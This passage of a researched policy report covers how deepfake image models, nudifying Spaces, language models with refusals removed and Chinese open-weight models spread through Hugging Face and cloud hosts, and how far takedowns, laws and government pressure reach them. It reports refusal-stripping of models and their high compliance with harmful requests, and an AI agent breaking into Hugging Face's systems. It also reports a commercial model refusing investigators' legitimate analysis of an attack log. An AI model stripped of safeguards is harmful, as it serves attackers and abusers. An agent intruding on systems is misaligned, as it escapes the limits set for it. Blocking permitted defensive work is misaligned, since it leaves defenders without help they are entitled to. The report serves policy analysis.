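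In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that more than 5,000 of the banned models were on Hugging Face. Their pages had titles like "LORA", the name of a common type of adapter, or "Test model", so visitors couldn't tell whom a model imitated or find it by searching for a celebrity's name. The reporter identified the copies using a list from Wagner and Cetinic, who had recorded the name and digital fingerprint of every deleted model.

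Hugging Face could in principle have used the same list, because most of the models were copies with unchanged fingerprints. Their uninformative titles hid them from casual visitors and from users who might have reported them, but didn't prevent an automated check against the list.

### The files and the index

The archivists kept their descriptions on a separate website. Each entry named a model, showed sample images and linked to one or more copies on Hugging Face. The website hosted no model files itself, and the files on Hugging Face had no names, so anyone who didn't already know where to look would have struggled to find a particular model without these entries.

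If Hugging Face deletes a file, the index still lists the model and what it could do, but the link no longer works. Users barely notice if the entry also links to a second copy. Otherwise, someone who kept the file has to upload it again and add a new link. Deleting files therefore works only if Hugging Face does it faster than a few volunteers can replace them.

Suppose instead that the index goes offline and every file stays up. People who saved the links can still download the models, but newcomers have to look through thousands of pages with nearly identical titles. All the models become harder to find at once, including copies on hubs that never agreed to remove anything. This would probably be temporary, since the index is much smaller than the files it describes and anyone with a backup could publish it elsewhere. Hugging Face doesn't run the index, so it couldn't take it offline.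 Only the index's operators or the companies that host it could.

A hub's third option is to close the accounts that upload the files. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) studied image models made for any use that the big hubs prohibit or restrict, including pornography and copyright infringement as well as deepfakes. The entries in one index of such models led to 3,820 files on Hugging Face, in 942 repositories belonging to only 424 accounts. About a third of the repositories held more than 100 model files. Four in five had no description or an empty one, and Hugging Face had labelled fewer than 12% as not suitable for all audiences. Closing a few hundred accounts would be far less work than judging files one by one, though it would also delete any harmless models those people had uploaded.

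### Hugging Face's response

Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. The models were still up more than a week after the report, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Transformer also found dozens of models with explicit file names, and one made for sexual images of an actress with a teenage appearance. A Hugging Face spokeswoman said the company was always working to identify content that broke its rules, and asked for reports of specific examples.

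Transformer sent Hugging Face the addresses of the models it had found. By 24 July Hugging Face had removed only some of them, and it had not banned the uploaders responsible for much of the archive. Transformer then checked those uploaders' accounts again and found many more models of the same kind.

The wording of Hugging Face's rules may have been part of the difficulty. They prohibited sexual content "created without explicit consent" but didn't explicitly ban models of real people, and an adapter that reproduces somebody's face can also make an ordinary portrait. This could explain hesitation over a file called "Test model", but hardly over one labelled as pornography of a named woman. Hugging Face acted on individual complaints and didn't look for what they had in common. Its handling of language models with their safeguards removed raises similar problems of purpose and evidence.

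### How much access was lost

Wagner and Cetinic's list contained at least 50,000 deleted models, and 404 Media found a little over 5,000 of them, or roughly 10%, on Hugging Face. More survived than that, because people also kept copies on their own disks and on other sites. The models on Hugging Face probably accounted for more than a tenth of earlier downloads, and perhaps far more, because volunteers had only a few days to work and presumably saved the popular models first.

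Later studies show that banned models can remain in use, but not how many were lost. From late January to early March 2026, Cui, Wu and Zhang followed a 4chan board where people request and trade fake sexual images, and collected links to 1,451 sexual models (*From Celebrities to Anyone*, 2026). A single archive supplied 98.7% of them, and 63.0% of the models shared through it had been deleted from their original site at least once. Wang and colleagues found 997 harmful models that Civitai had removed but that were still available through the index they studied. Cui and colleagues counted only links that still worked, and Wang and colleagues started from models the index already listed, so neither study would include a model that vanished completely in May 2025.

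Models of real people appear to have become harder for an ordinary visitor to find. When Wang and colleagues searched eight hubs, with data up to May 2026, they classified only 935 models as imitations of real people. The difference from the earlier 35,000 does not show that 97% had gone, because the researchers searched by keyword and would have missed many models named only after a person. Still, banned models on Hugging Face lacked the search box, sample images and ranking of popular creators that Civitai had offered.

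The images themselves may not have become rarer. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examined three websites after a large deepfake site closed in May 2025 and the United States adopted the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which targets the publication of intimate images without consent. It estimated how much sharing there would have been on each site without these events, and found that sharing persisted and that some of it had moved to the other sites. Civitai's ban came in the same month. The study didn't test the ban's effect, but a severe shortage of usable models should have reduced sharing.

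The ban therefore seems to have made the models harder to come across by chance, but it also moved a substantial number of them to a place that committed users soon learned about. People on the board that Cui and colleagues studied could follow a link in a discussion thread instead of searching Civitai. The ban may have stopped people who had never heard of the archive from finding the models, but nobody has counted such people.

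### Tools that need only one photograph

Models of one person were most useful for targeting celebrities with many photographs online. Newer tools can make a fake nude image from a single picture of someone, or turn that picture into a short sexual video. Cui and colleagues found that 55.8% of the fake sexual images and videos on the board depicted people who weren't celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research on other sites. Even if perfectly enforced, a ban on models of named people would do little to protect people from tools that need only one photograph of them.

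Hugging Face offers tools of this newer kind in its Spaces, demos that run in a browser on the company's servers. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, investigated them in June and July 2026. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) describes three tests.

The researchers first had a language model read the source code of popular Spaces, up to 100 for each of 14 tasks. Only 3% of the audited Spaces checked the images or videos they produced, and none checked what users submitted. The researchers then asked each of the nine models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture. They used one plain request and did not try to get around safeguards. Seven of the nine models complied.

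For the third test, the researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. An AI model sorted these, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. The model classed about 790 (73%) as sexual. Of those, 83% were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 95% of the people targeted were women. About 50 requests, or 6.7% of the sexual ones, concerned a child. Only 3.6% of requests involved recognisable people.

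Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a lower bound because they hadn't advertised their Spaces for sexual use. It could also be too high. Users who got an error message may have reworded their requests and tried again, and people refused by other services may have been trying every free tool they could find. The researchers didn't record accounts, so they couldn't tell how many people made the requests, and they didn't know how many pictures showed real people. But the test shows that people brought such requests to an ordinary-looking editing tool without encouragement.

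Hugging Face can add a filter to a Space or shut the Space down for everyone at once, just as an inference provider can with a model it runs. In August, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reported that the group had built a prototype that automatically tests Spaces to find those that can produce such images. A hub with a similar tool wouldn't need to rely on titles, descriptions or complaints to find them.

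### Laws that reach the tools

When Transformer wrote about the archive in July 2025, sharing sexual images of people without their consent was illegal in the United States and Britain, but neither country had explicitly banned distributing the tools to make them. The European Union and Britain have since passed laws on these tools.

The EU's ban is an amendment to its AI Act and applies from 2 December 2026. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, it covers placing a prohibited AI system on the market, putting it into service and using it. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) describes two kinds of prohibited system: those that generate realistic intimate material of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, and those that generate child sexual abuse material. Even if a provider doesn't intend this use, the ban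 applies when such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible. Bouchaud and Semenzin add that it covers systems without reasonable safeguards. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that the ban therefore applies to general-purpose providers as well as purpose-built undressing apps.

An image editor that undresses a stranger in a photo in response to one plain sentence seems to fit this description well. An adapter in an archive is a harder case because it does nothing until someone combines it with a base model and software, so its uploader could argue that it isn't an AI system. It is also unclear whether a hub places a system on the market by hosting it, or whether only the uploader does. This matters because regulators can find Hugging Face much more easily than the owner of an anonymous account.

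Britain's law is narrower in subject but covers more people. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 became law on 29 April, according to Datalaw's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 New Offences*, though many of its offences needed a further order to take effect. One of the Act's offences is making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a "CSA image-generator", meaning something made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* gives a maximum sentence of five years. The official text of the section, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, was still marked "Prospective" in late August 2026, so the offence was not in force then.

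The offence applies to any person, which could include a hub that knowingly offered such a model. It would not make a general image model illegal merely because somebody could misuse it, since the model must have been made or adapted for the purpose. Unlike a takedown or a payment processor's threat, the offence also covers a copy on a private disk. The police would still have to find that copy, but having downloaded it before the hub removed it would no longer make it lawful to keep.

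## Hugging Face and models with their safeguards removed

Developers usually train a language model to refuse some requests, such as those to write ransomware. Anyone with some technical skill can modify an open-weight model so that it refuses far fewer of them. Hugging Face hosts thousands of these modified models, and many publishers advertise the change with a word like "uncensored" in the model's name. Such names make the models much easier to find than those that Civitai's users re-uploaded under titles like "Test model". Hugging Face has removed at least one uncensored model, but its rules don't clearly ban them.

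### How many there are

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) gives the most detailed count of models with their safeguards removed. Sokhansanj used a program to search the names, tags and documentation of models on Hugging Face for 18 terms, including "uncensored", "jailbreak" and "unsafe", and then filter out image generators and other models that don't produce text. This left 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts as of 9 September 2025, or about 0.4% of the more than 2 million models on the hub. Together they had 43.1 million recorded downloads, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

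Derivatives of Llama made up just over half of the repositories. Qwen came second, and its share rose from 16.6% of the repositories created before March 2025 to 32.1% of those created afterwards. The share of Google's Gemma rose from 4.2% to 11.9%. The most common model size was about 8 billion parameters, which fits on a mid-range graphics card. People who want such a model mostly have to run it themselves, because inference providers rarely offer one. Sokhansanj found only one among the 529 models on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many providers.

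The top 20 accounts hosted 54% of the repositories and received 85.8% of the downloads, and a single account received 21.5%. Hugging Face could therefore affect most of this distribution by acting on 20 accounts. But several of the biggest accounts seem to belong to people who convert other people's models into convenient formats, and at least one also converted ordinary models. Closing such an account would remove harmless models too, and the versions without safeguards would still be available from whoever made them.

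Keyword search wrongly includes some models and misses others. Two of the 18 terms were spellings of "role-play", and people make role-play models for interactive fiction without necessarily removing any refusals. Sokhansanj also kept ambiguous cases. The search missed any model whose publisher used different words or said nothing. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) describes a model that probably lacks safeguards because of its training data. To find other such models, the researchers mapped how models on Hugging Face descend from one another and which datasets they share, then used a small set of known cases to predict which of the rest lack safeguards.

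Sokhansanj also tested whether the labels are accurate by sending 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five ordinary ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged the answers, and its judgements matched Sokhansanj's in 99.7% of a sample of 300. The modified models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for the ordinary models. So a model labelled as having its refusals removed has usually lost most of them. But 18 of the 20 modified models had such a label in their names, so the test provides little evidence about the role-play models in the larger count.

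Two counts from 2026 rely only on labels or tags. ThreatDown's *The guardrails problem just played out on both sides* reports more than 6,000 models whose publishers label them as having no guardrails, with 22 million downloads in 30 days. Stokel-Walker reports more than 6,500 for July. ThreatDown, a security company, used its figures to promote a report on cybercrime and does not seem to have tested the models.

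Downloads of these models probably increased, but ThreatDown's and Sokhansanj's counts can't show by how much because they use different definitions, and neither counts users. ThreatDown's figure for one month was about half of the total Sokhansanj had recorded for all time. ThreatDown also found that the number of new models rose from 75 in July 2025 to 822 in April 2026. However, Sokhansanj's data contain roughly 500 new repositories a month between March and early September 2025, so ThreatDown must have searched for a much narrower set of labels. Some of the growth it found may come from publishers adopting those labels.

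### What the content policy covers

Hugging Face's content policy has two rules that could apply to a model modified for cyberattacks. According to the extract in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, one bans content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and the other bans content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". Clear violations are subject to immediate action.

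Neither rule mentions a model that no longer refuses requests. Such a model will write a virus if asked, but it will also summarise a meeting, and its publisher can say it was designed to do whatever users want. Stokel-Walker also points out that removing a model's safeguards doesn't necessarily mean designing it for attacks.

The rules are much easier to apply to ordinary malware, which harms whoever runs it regardless of their intent, than to a model without refusals, which does nothing until someone types a request. In May 2026, Hugging Face disabled access to a repository that impersonated an OpenAI model and installed data-stealing software on the computers of people who ran it. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the repository had shown about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though the attackers had probably inflated the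 number. Researchers found six more repositories with similar code, one of which the publisher had advertised as uncensored.

ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* quotes a clause, apparently written for Australian users, that requires them to minimise, before uploading a model, the risk that it could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. The clause is about what a model could do rather than what it is for. Someone who deliberately removes all of a model's refusals would struggle to show that they had minimised this risk. A strict reading would therefore bar the users it covers from uploading many of these derivatives, but Hugging Face doesn't seem to read it that way.

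The policy's central idea is consent. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* explains that this covers what users see and how the site represents people's identities. Consent is a useful test for a model that copies an identifiable person's voice, because that person can be asked, but it is less useful for a model that can help with hacking, because nobody knows who the victims will be when the publisher uploads it.

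Hugging Face can act without a precise rule. Its *Terms of Service* (2022) allowed it to remove content "at our sole discretion" if it had a concern. ConductAtlas reads a clause in the current policy as also letting the company restrict other content case by case as machine learning changes. Hugging Face's options include removing a model, disabling access to it and suspending the publisher's account. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face may unrank Content* (2026) lists a milder option, unranking, which presumably makes a model less prominent on the site.

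### How Hugging Face handles reports

Users can report a model to Hugging Face by clicking "Report the repository", choosing a reason and describing the problem. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, this opens a public discussion. The publisher can see the accusation and answer it, and others can judge whether the company treated both sides fairly. But anyone who reports a popular uncensored model must do so in front of the people who like it, and a public discussion of the model's dangers may attract more users to it.

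Staff also respond to private reports. In the notice *Illegal or restricted content*, Hugging Face employee no-mad told the owner of a browser demo that its gallery contained prohibited material. Staff had flagged the demo, but the owner could still edit it, and no-mad offered to reinstate it once the owner removed the material or added guardrails. This is a sensible way to treat someone who has made a mistake, but it is little use with a publisher who removed a model's refusals on purpose, because restoring them would defeat the point of the model.

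### Singing presidents

The Xi Jinping voice models are the older example of uneven enforcement. Hugging Face removed one in 2023 because the licence of the underlying software banned political uses. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that there were several such models and that a co-founder of the company gave a second reason for removing one: Hugging Face's own terms banned impersonating people without their consent. 404 Media then found models on the hub that did essentially the same thing with the voice of Joe Biden, the US president at the time.

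The second reason applies to Biden as much as to Xi, unless Biden had consented to the use of his voice. Hugging Face may have had a motive to please the Chinese government, because a few weeks earlier it had confirmed that China was blocking its site, and called the block "regrettable". A more ordinary explanation is that somebody complained about the Xi models and nobody complained about the Biden ones. If Hugging Face mostly waits for complaints, it will treat similar models differently even when its staff have no political preference, and people with lawyers or a government behind them will get more models removed.

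### One removal among many cyber models

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 with a name indicating it was for offensive cyber use. Stokel-Walker reported in November that the same publisher still had other models on the hub, including another modified version of GLM-5.3. The publisher claimed that this version refused just 7.5% of harmful requests. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it.

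Hugging Face left up other publishers' models that were marketed for attacks just as explicitly. One model's makers said it was built for offensive cybersecurity and claimed that it had produced working ransomware and keyloggers, programs that secretly record what someone types. Hugging Face was therefore not consistently applying a rule against models whose names or other marketing advertise attacks. Such a rule might have been defensible, because the marketing shows what a model is designed for. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's question about why it had removed one model and left the others.

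In a letter dated 30 July, Senator Maggie Hassan, the ranking member of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, asked Hugging Face's chief executive how the company ensured that the third-party tools it hosts followed its policies (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). The letter was mainly about sexual images. Some models advertise a prohibited use in their names, and a search would find many of these violations in minutes.

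Even if the hub consistently enforced a rule about marketing, the effect would be limited, because the publisher could upload the same weights under a neutral name. The hub would no longer carry an advertisement aimed at attackers, but attackers could still download the model.

### The case for leaving them up

Hugging Face itself had trouble with refusals in July 2026, after an AI agent broke into its systems. Its staff tried to use a commercial model to analyse the attack log, which contained more than 17,000 recorded events according to The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent*. The log was full of real attack commands, and the model's safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own servers. In a statement quoted in The Hacker News'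 *World's Largest AI Model Repository Hugging Face Breached by Autonomous AI Agent* (2026), the company advised other defenders to have such a model ready before they need it.

The incident is good evidence that refusals can hinder defenders, but weaker evidence for hosting derivatives with refusals removed, because GLM 5.2, an ordinary release with whatever safeguards Z.AI had given it, was good enough for the defenders. ThreatDown points out that the attack came from OpenAI models running with reduced refusals in an internal test, so fewer refusals had also made the attack possible.

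Some refusals have nothing to do with crime. Sokhansanj's 50 unsafe requests included one for a poem praising Taiwan's sovereignty or Tibetan independence, because Chinese rules restrict such material. Outside China, few people would want a hub to delete a model for writing that poem. A developer of software for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that the process turns a model into "an answering machine". He also claims that most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, a Chinese-language summary of Stokel-Walker's article. He has an obvious interest in making that claim, and neither article gives figures for it. But researchers do need some of these models. Sokhansanj, for example, had to download them to measure how they behave.

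A ban would also be hard to define. Some developers publish models that never had safeguards, so a rule against removing safeguards would treat a derivative more harshly than an official model that behaves the same way. A rule based on behaviour would avoid this, but Hugging Face would have to decide which requests a model must refuse and how often, because ordinary models can comply with unsafe requests too. One of the five that Sokhansanj tested, a small official DeepSeek release, complied with 39% of them.

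### The case for removal

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves. But he told Stokel-Walker that doing so is different from distributing finished models to everyone, and called the models "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He also acknowledged that security professionals can use them to investigate vulnerabilities.

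The case against distributing models with their safeguards removed gets stronger as the original models improve. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September 2026 and found that it wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, a version with its safety restrictions removed complied with every harmful request. An uncensored model that could barely program mostly produced offensive text, but giving strangers one that can attack a browser is more serious. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits of such models don't outweigh the risks.

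Andrew Arditi, whose research contributed to the techniques for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". He would like developers to find ways to customise a model without removing nearly all of its restrictions. Such methods would help the defender who needs an attack log explained and the user who wants the poem about Taiwan, and would give people fewer good reasons to download a model that refuses nothing.

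Hugging Face could also separate these users to some extent without a complete ban. It could remove models marketed for attacks, which its policy already seems to prohibit, and require an access gate for the rest. A gate would take a researcher a few minutes to get through, and would at least show Hugging Face which accounts had downloaded the model. If publishers responded by dropping their labels, Hugging Face would have to test models directly. Sokhansanj's method suggests that it could automate much of this testing, since even the open-weight gpt-oss-120b matched the human judgement of whether a model had complied in 94.3% of the sample.

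### Nvidia's purchase of the hub

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that run AI models, announced in September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face. Hugging Face's content policy has not visibly changed since. ConductAtlas began capturing the policy in May and had recorded no change by 21 October, when the text was still dated 10 April 2025. Hugging Face removed the GLM-5.3 derivative after the announcement, but there is no sign that Nvidia was involved.

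Nvidia, the new owner, has reasons both to keep these derivatives available and to remove them. It sells graphics cards that can run the most common ones at home, so it benefits from a large supply of free models. But it has far more to lose than Hugging Face had if a government or a major customer objects to what the hub distributes. An official who wants a model taken down could now pressure Nvidia, which needs export licences, as well as the hub's staff.

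## Pressure on inference providers and cloud hosts over Chinese models

A typical uncensored model on Hugging Face runs on a home graphics card, so once somebody has the file, no company can stop them from using it. The most capable open-weight models are much larger, so although anyone may download them, most people who want to use one have to pay a company to run it. A government can pressure that company. American officials have considered pressuring companies that run Chinese models, which are among the best and cheapest available. By early December 2026 they had mostly not done so, and the strongest rule they had adopted concerned the training of future models.

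### How much memory a model needs

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in a computer's memory:

memory for weights (in bytes) = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 7 billion parameters at 4 bits each therefore needs 3.5 gigabytes, and one with 1 trillion needs 500 gigabytes.

| Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Hardware that could hold the 4-bit version |
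|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 3.5 GB | An ordinary home computer |
| 117 billion (about the size of gpt-oss-120b) | 234 GB | 58 GB | One data-centre card with 80 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2 TB | 500 GB | A server with eight such cards |
| 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB | Three such servers |

The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. Llama 2 7B, for example, has 32 layers, and each layer stores two lists of 4,096 numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). At 2 bytes per number, that is about half a megabyte per token, or roughly 2 gigabytes for the 4,096 tokens the model can handle at once. A host needs separate working memory for each customer it serves simultaneously.

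The last row of the table shows the size of Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Moonshot first offered K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later. *Kimi's Tightrope*, by Graham and Xu, gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes, which works out at about 4.5 bits per parameter. Just holding the weights in memory takes 20 cards with 80 gigabytes each. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. This saves a lot of computation but little memory, because the next token may need different parameters.

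Few customers are likely to run K3 on their own machines, according to analysts cited in Reuters' *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*. The rest depend on Moonshot or another host.

### What a host knows

An inference provider that sells access to K3 knows which model it is running, because it installed the model and advertises it by name. 腾讯科技's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成*, a Chinese-language report on Moonshot's business, reports more than ten providers of K3, including Together AI, Fireworks and DigitalOcean. DigitalOcean had to choose the hardware, adapt its software and check the results against Moonshot's benchmarks. If an official asked it to stop, it could switch the model off for all its customers the same day.

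Some companies sell access to models they don't run. OpenRouter, for example, passes each request to a provider and returns the answer. OpenRouter also knows which model each request is for, but if it removed K3 from its list, customers could still go directly to Together AI.

A cloud company that rents out machines knows much less. It knows who is paying, how many AI chips they use and for how long, but the customer chooses the software and loads the weights. The company could look for signs of a particular model, but it would have to inspect data that customers expect it to leave alone. Large companies often run both kinds of business. Amazon could remove a model from the list of models it offers while a customer ran the same model, unnoticed, on machines rented from Amazon.

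In February 2025, South Korea's data protection authority had DeepSeek's chatbot temporarily removed from local app stores because the company was sending user data abroad without consent, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*. The app returned after DeepSeek dealt with the complaint. The authority had this leverage because the app connected to DeepSeek's servers. Removing the app would not have affected a company in Seoul that ran its own copy of DeepSeek's R1 model.

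### The contract in K3's licence

Many earlier Chinese models came under permissive licences, so a provider could host them without speaking to the developer. But Moonshot's licence for K3 requires a company that sells "model as a service" to sign a separate agreement before using the model commercially if it and its affiliates have revenue above $20 million a year. Graham and Xu call the threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

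The licence's definition, quoted in The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*, covers businesses that give others meaningful control over a model's inputs, settings or training data. It excludes services that only relay requests, which seems to exempt OpenRouter. It also excludes products that use the model only within particular features, so an airline could use K3 in its booking assistant without a special agreement, though the licence imposes a branding obligation on very large companies.

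In August 2026, Reuters reported that Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google and wanted up to 30% of their revenue from K3. The talks were at an early stage, and the parties still disagreed about how to audit the number of tokens sold. Some smaller cloud platforms had already signed similar agreements.

These contracts give Moonshot some control over models it has already published. It knows which large companies host K3, and it might be able to end an agreement and require a host to stop, depending on the terms, which are private. This would be more useful than the termination clause in Meta's Llama licence, because a cloud company is easy to find and has a lot to lose. But the control still depends on the licence, and if copyright doesn't cover weights, a provider that never signed a contract might be free to host K3, though few large companies would want to test this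 in court.

Graham and Xu point out that the contracts also create a new risk for Moonshot. A government that wants American companies to stop hosting K3 can now prohibit dealings with Moonshot, without needing a rule about model files. Large hosts could then no longer sign the contracts or pay Moonshot.

### What Washington considered

The options that officials discussed after K3's release were mostly a year old. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four that the administration considered in 2025. The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, and circulated draft rules against Chinese open-weight models under its supply-chain powers. Security officials considered an advisory discouraging American companies from using Chinese models, and the White House considered an executive order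 on companies that host them. Officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation stopped all four, but some of them have since left, and K3's release revived the ideas.

Blacklisting a Chinese developer by adding it to the Entity List would mainly restrict what American companies may supply to it, and downloading a model that the developer has published does not supply it with anything. A source told Axios, however, that blacklisting would effectively cut off American access to the developers' models without a licence. Zhipu, which publishes its GLM models as Z.AI, is already on the list, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another House committee. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase nevertheless runs Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in production, according to its chief executive, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving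 push to ban Chinese AI models*.

A listing might hurt K3 more than it hurt GLM-5.2, which has the MIT licence and needs no contract. Cloud companies would have to check whether anything they sent Moonshot under their agreements, such as technical data about their systems, counted as a restricted export. Financial sanctions would be harsher because they can forbid all payments. Singh reports in *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened both measures in July against Chinese companies that illegally copied American AI technology. American officials accuse Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, which means training its own model on their outputs. Moonshot says K3's performance came from changes to its architecture.

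The executive order would have allowed American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. No host could honestly guarantee the security of a large neural network, Chinese or not. At Moonshot's own price of $15 per million output tokens, a customer that buys a billion tokens pays $15,000, and a single serious breach could cost the host far more than it would ever earn from that customer. Most large providers would probably have dropped the models, so the order could have had the same effect as a ban.

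One of Axios' sources described the actual approach as "slower and more durable" than a ban, relying on procurement rules, threats of blacklisting and public pressure on companies that use the models. A plan that became public in November 2026 fits this description. According to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models. It wasn't clear whether the idea had much support. A disclosure rule would apply to the company that uses a model, so in principle it would also cover models on private servers, though officials would struggle to check those.

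### What it adopted

In August the White House exempted open-weight models, including Chinese ones, from government testing under its new AI safety framework, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The framework is voluntary and unpublished. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that it contains an explicit statement that it should not be read as restricting open models after release. In September the National Security Agency and two other agencies issued an advisory about Chinese developers, but it reportedly warned about copying from American models, whereas the idea from 2025 was to discourage companies from using Chinese ones.

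One restriction on use is in force. The Department of Homeland Security has excluded DeepSeek's technology from federal civilian agencies' systems, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The exclusion applies only to DeepSeek, and Reuters reported in September that a US government website was using a model from Alibaba, another Chinese developer, to help people search proposed federal regulations.

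The Commerce Department's main new rule took effect on 19 November. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), it covers certain data centres outside the United States that remotely provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China and some other countries. Operators already providing this service need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and officials will decide case by case.

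The rule puts pressure on cloud hosts, but it affects the training of new models more than the use of old ones. It also fits the information a cloud company has, since the company knows where a customer is based and how much computing power it rents, but can't easily tell which model the customer is running. VOA cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations as saying that the gap between major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if the company lost all its overseas computing. Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.5, was already late, and one source thought the restrictions could delay it until 2027. Chinese developers may be able to make up some of the loss with Huawei's chips. The rule can't withdraw K3 or GLM-5.3, because Moonshot and Zhipu have finished training them and published the weights.

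| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it would affect directly |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklisting more Chinese developers | Considered in 2025, threatened in 2026; Reuters found no punitive action by November | The developers and their American suppliers |
| Financial sanctions | Threatened in July 2026 | The developers and anyone who pays them |
| Liability for hosts | Considered and dropped in 2025; discussed again in 2026 | American inference providers and clouds |
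| Supply-chain rules | Drafted and dropped in 2025 | American companies that use the models |
| Public disclosure of use | Under discussion in November 2026 | American companies that use the models |
| Ban in federal systems and contract work | Two House committee chairmen recommended it in November 2026 | Agencies and their contractors |
| Exclusion of DeepSeek from civilian agencies | In force | Federal civilian agencies |
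| Permission for overseas computing | In force since 19 November 2026 | Data centres abroad with Chinese customers |

### The congressional inquiry

The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China began investigating American users of Chinese models in April 2026. They wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere (which makes the coding tool Cursor), and later to the delivery company DoorDash. None of the three had to give up a model, but they had to explain their choice to use Chinese models, and the letters drew attention to that choice, which few customers had noticed.

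CNA's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* quotes Airbnb as saying that it used only a few Chinese models, all through approved providers based in the United States, to keep its data separate and protected. That is a good answer to the worry that Beijing might read customers' messages. It also makes hosts look even more important, because Airbnb could lose these models if a handful of American providers stopped offering them.

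The committees' report appeared on 20 November with 12 recommendations. The chairmen wanted Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. They also proposed an AI "bill of materials", a list of the models and components inside a product. Congress has not enacted any of these proposals. A ban on using Chinese models in contract work would probably also reduce their use well beyond those contracts, because a company that sells to the government might not want to maintain two sets of tools. According to Yeni Şafak's summary, the report did not establish that any of the three companies had suffered a cyberattack or leaked sensitive data because of a Chinese model.

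The best public evidence of how much Americans use these models comes from OpenRouter. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites the report's figure that 60% of the tokens in American requests there in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Reuters reported that the three most popular models on OpenRouter in October were all Chinese.

These figures are a poor guide to the whole market. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare models and prices, while many OpenAI and Anthropic customers buy directly from those companies and don't appear in its data. Token counts also overstate cheap models' share of revenue. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, according to the report. If that price difference applied to all usage, open-weight models with 60% of the tokens would earn less than 5% of the revenue. But the data also omit companies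 that run models on private servers, and the committees warned that this could make the figures far too low.

OpenRouter's data do cover the group relevant to pressure on hosts, though, because every one of those tokens came from a provider that could stop offering the model. The data omit private servers, which such pressure would barely affect.

### Ways around the hosts

The easiest way around an American restriction is to use a host in another country. Moonshot sells K3 through its own service, and some foreign providers would presumably keep offering it. Tom's Hardware notes that an individual or small company could get past a block with a VPN, which hides the user's location, though payment restrictions would still be an obstacle.

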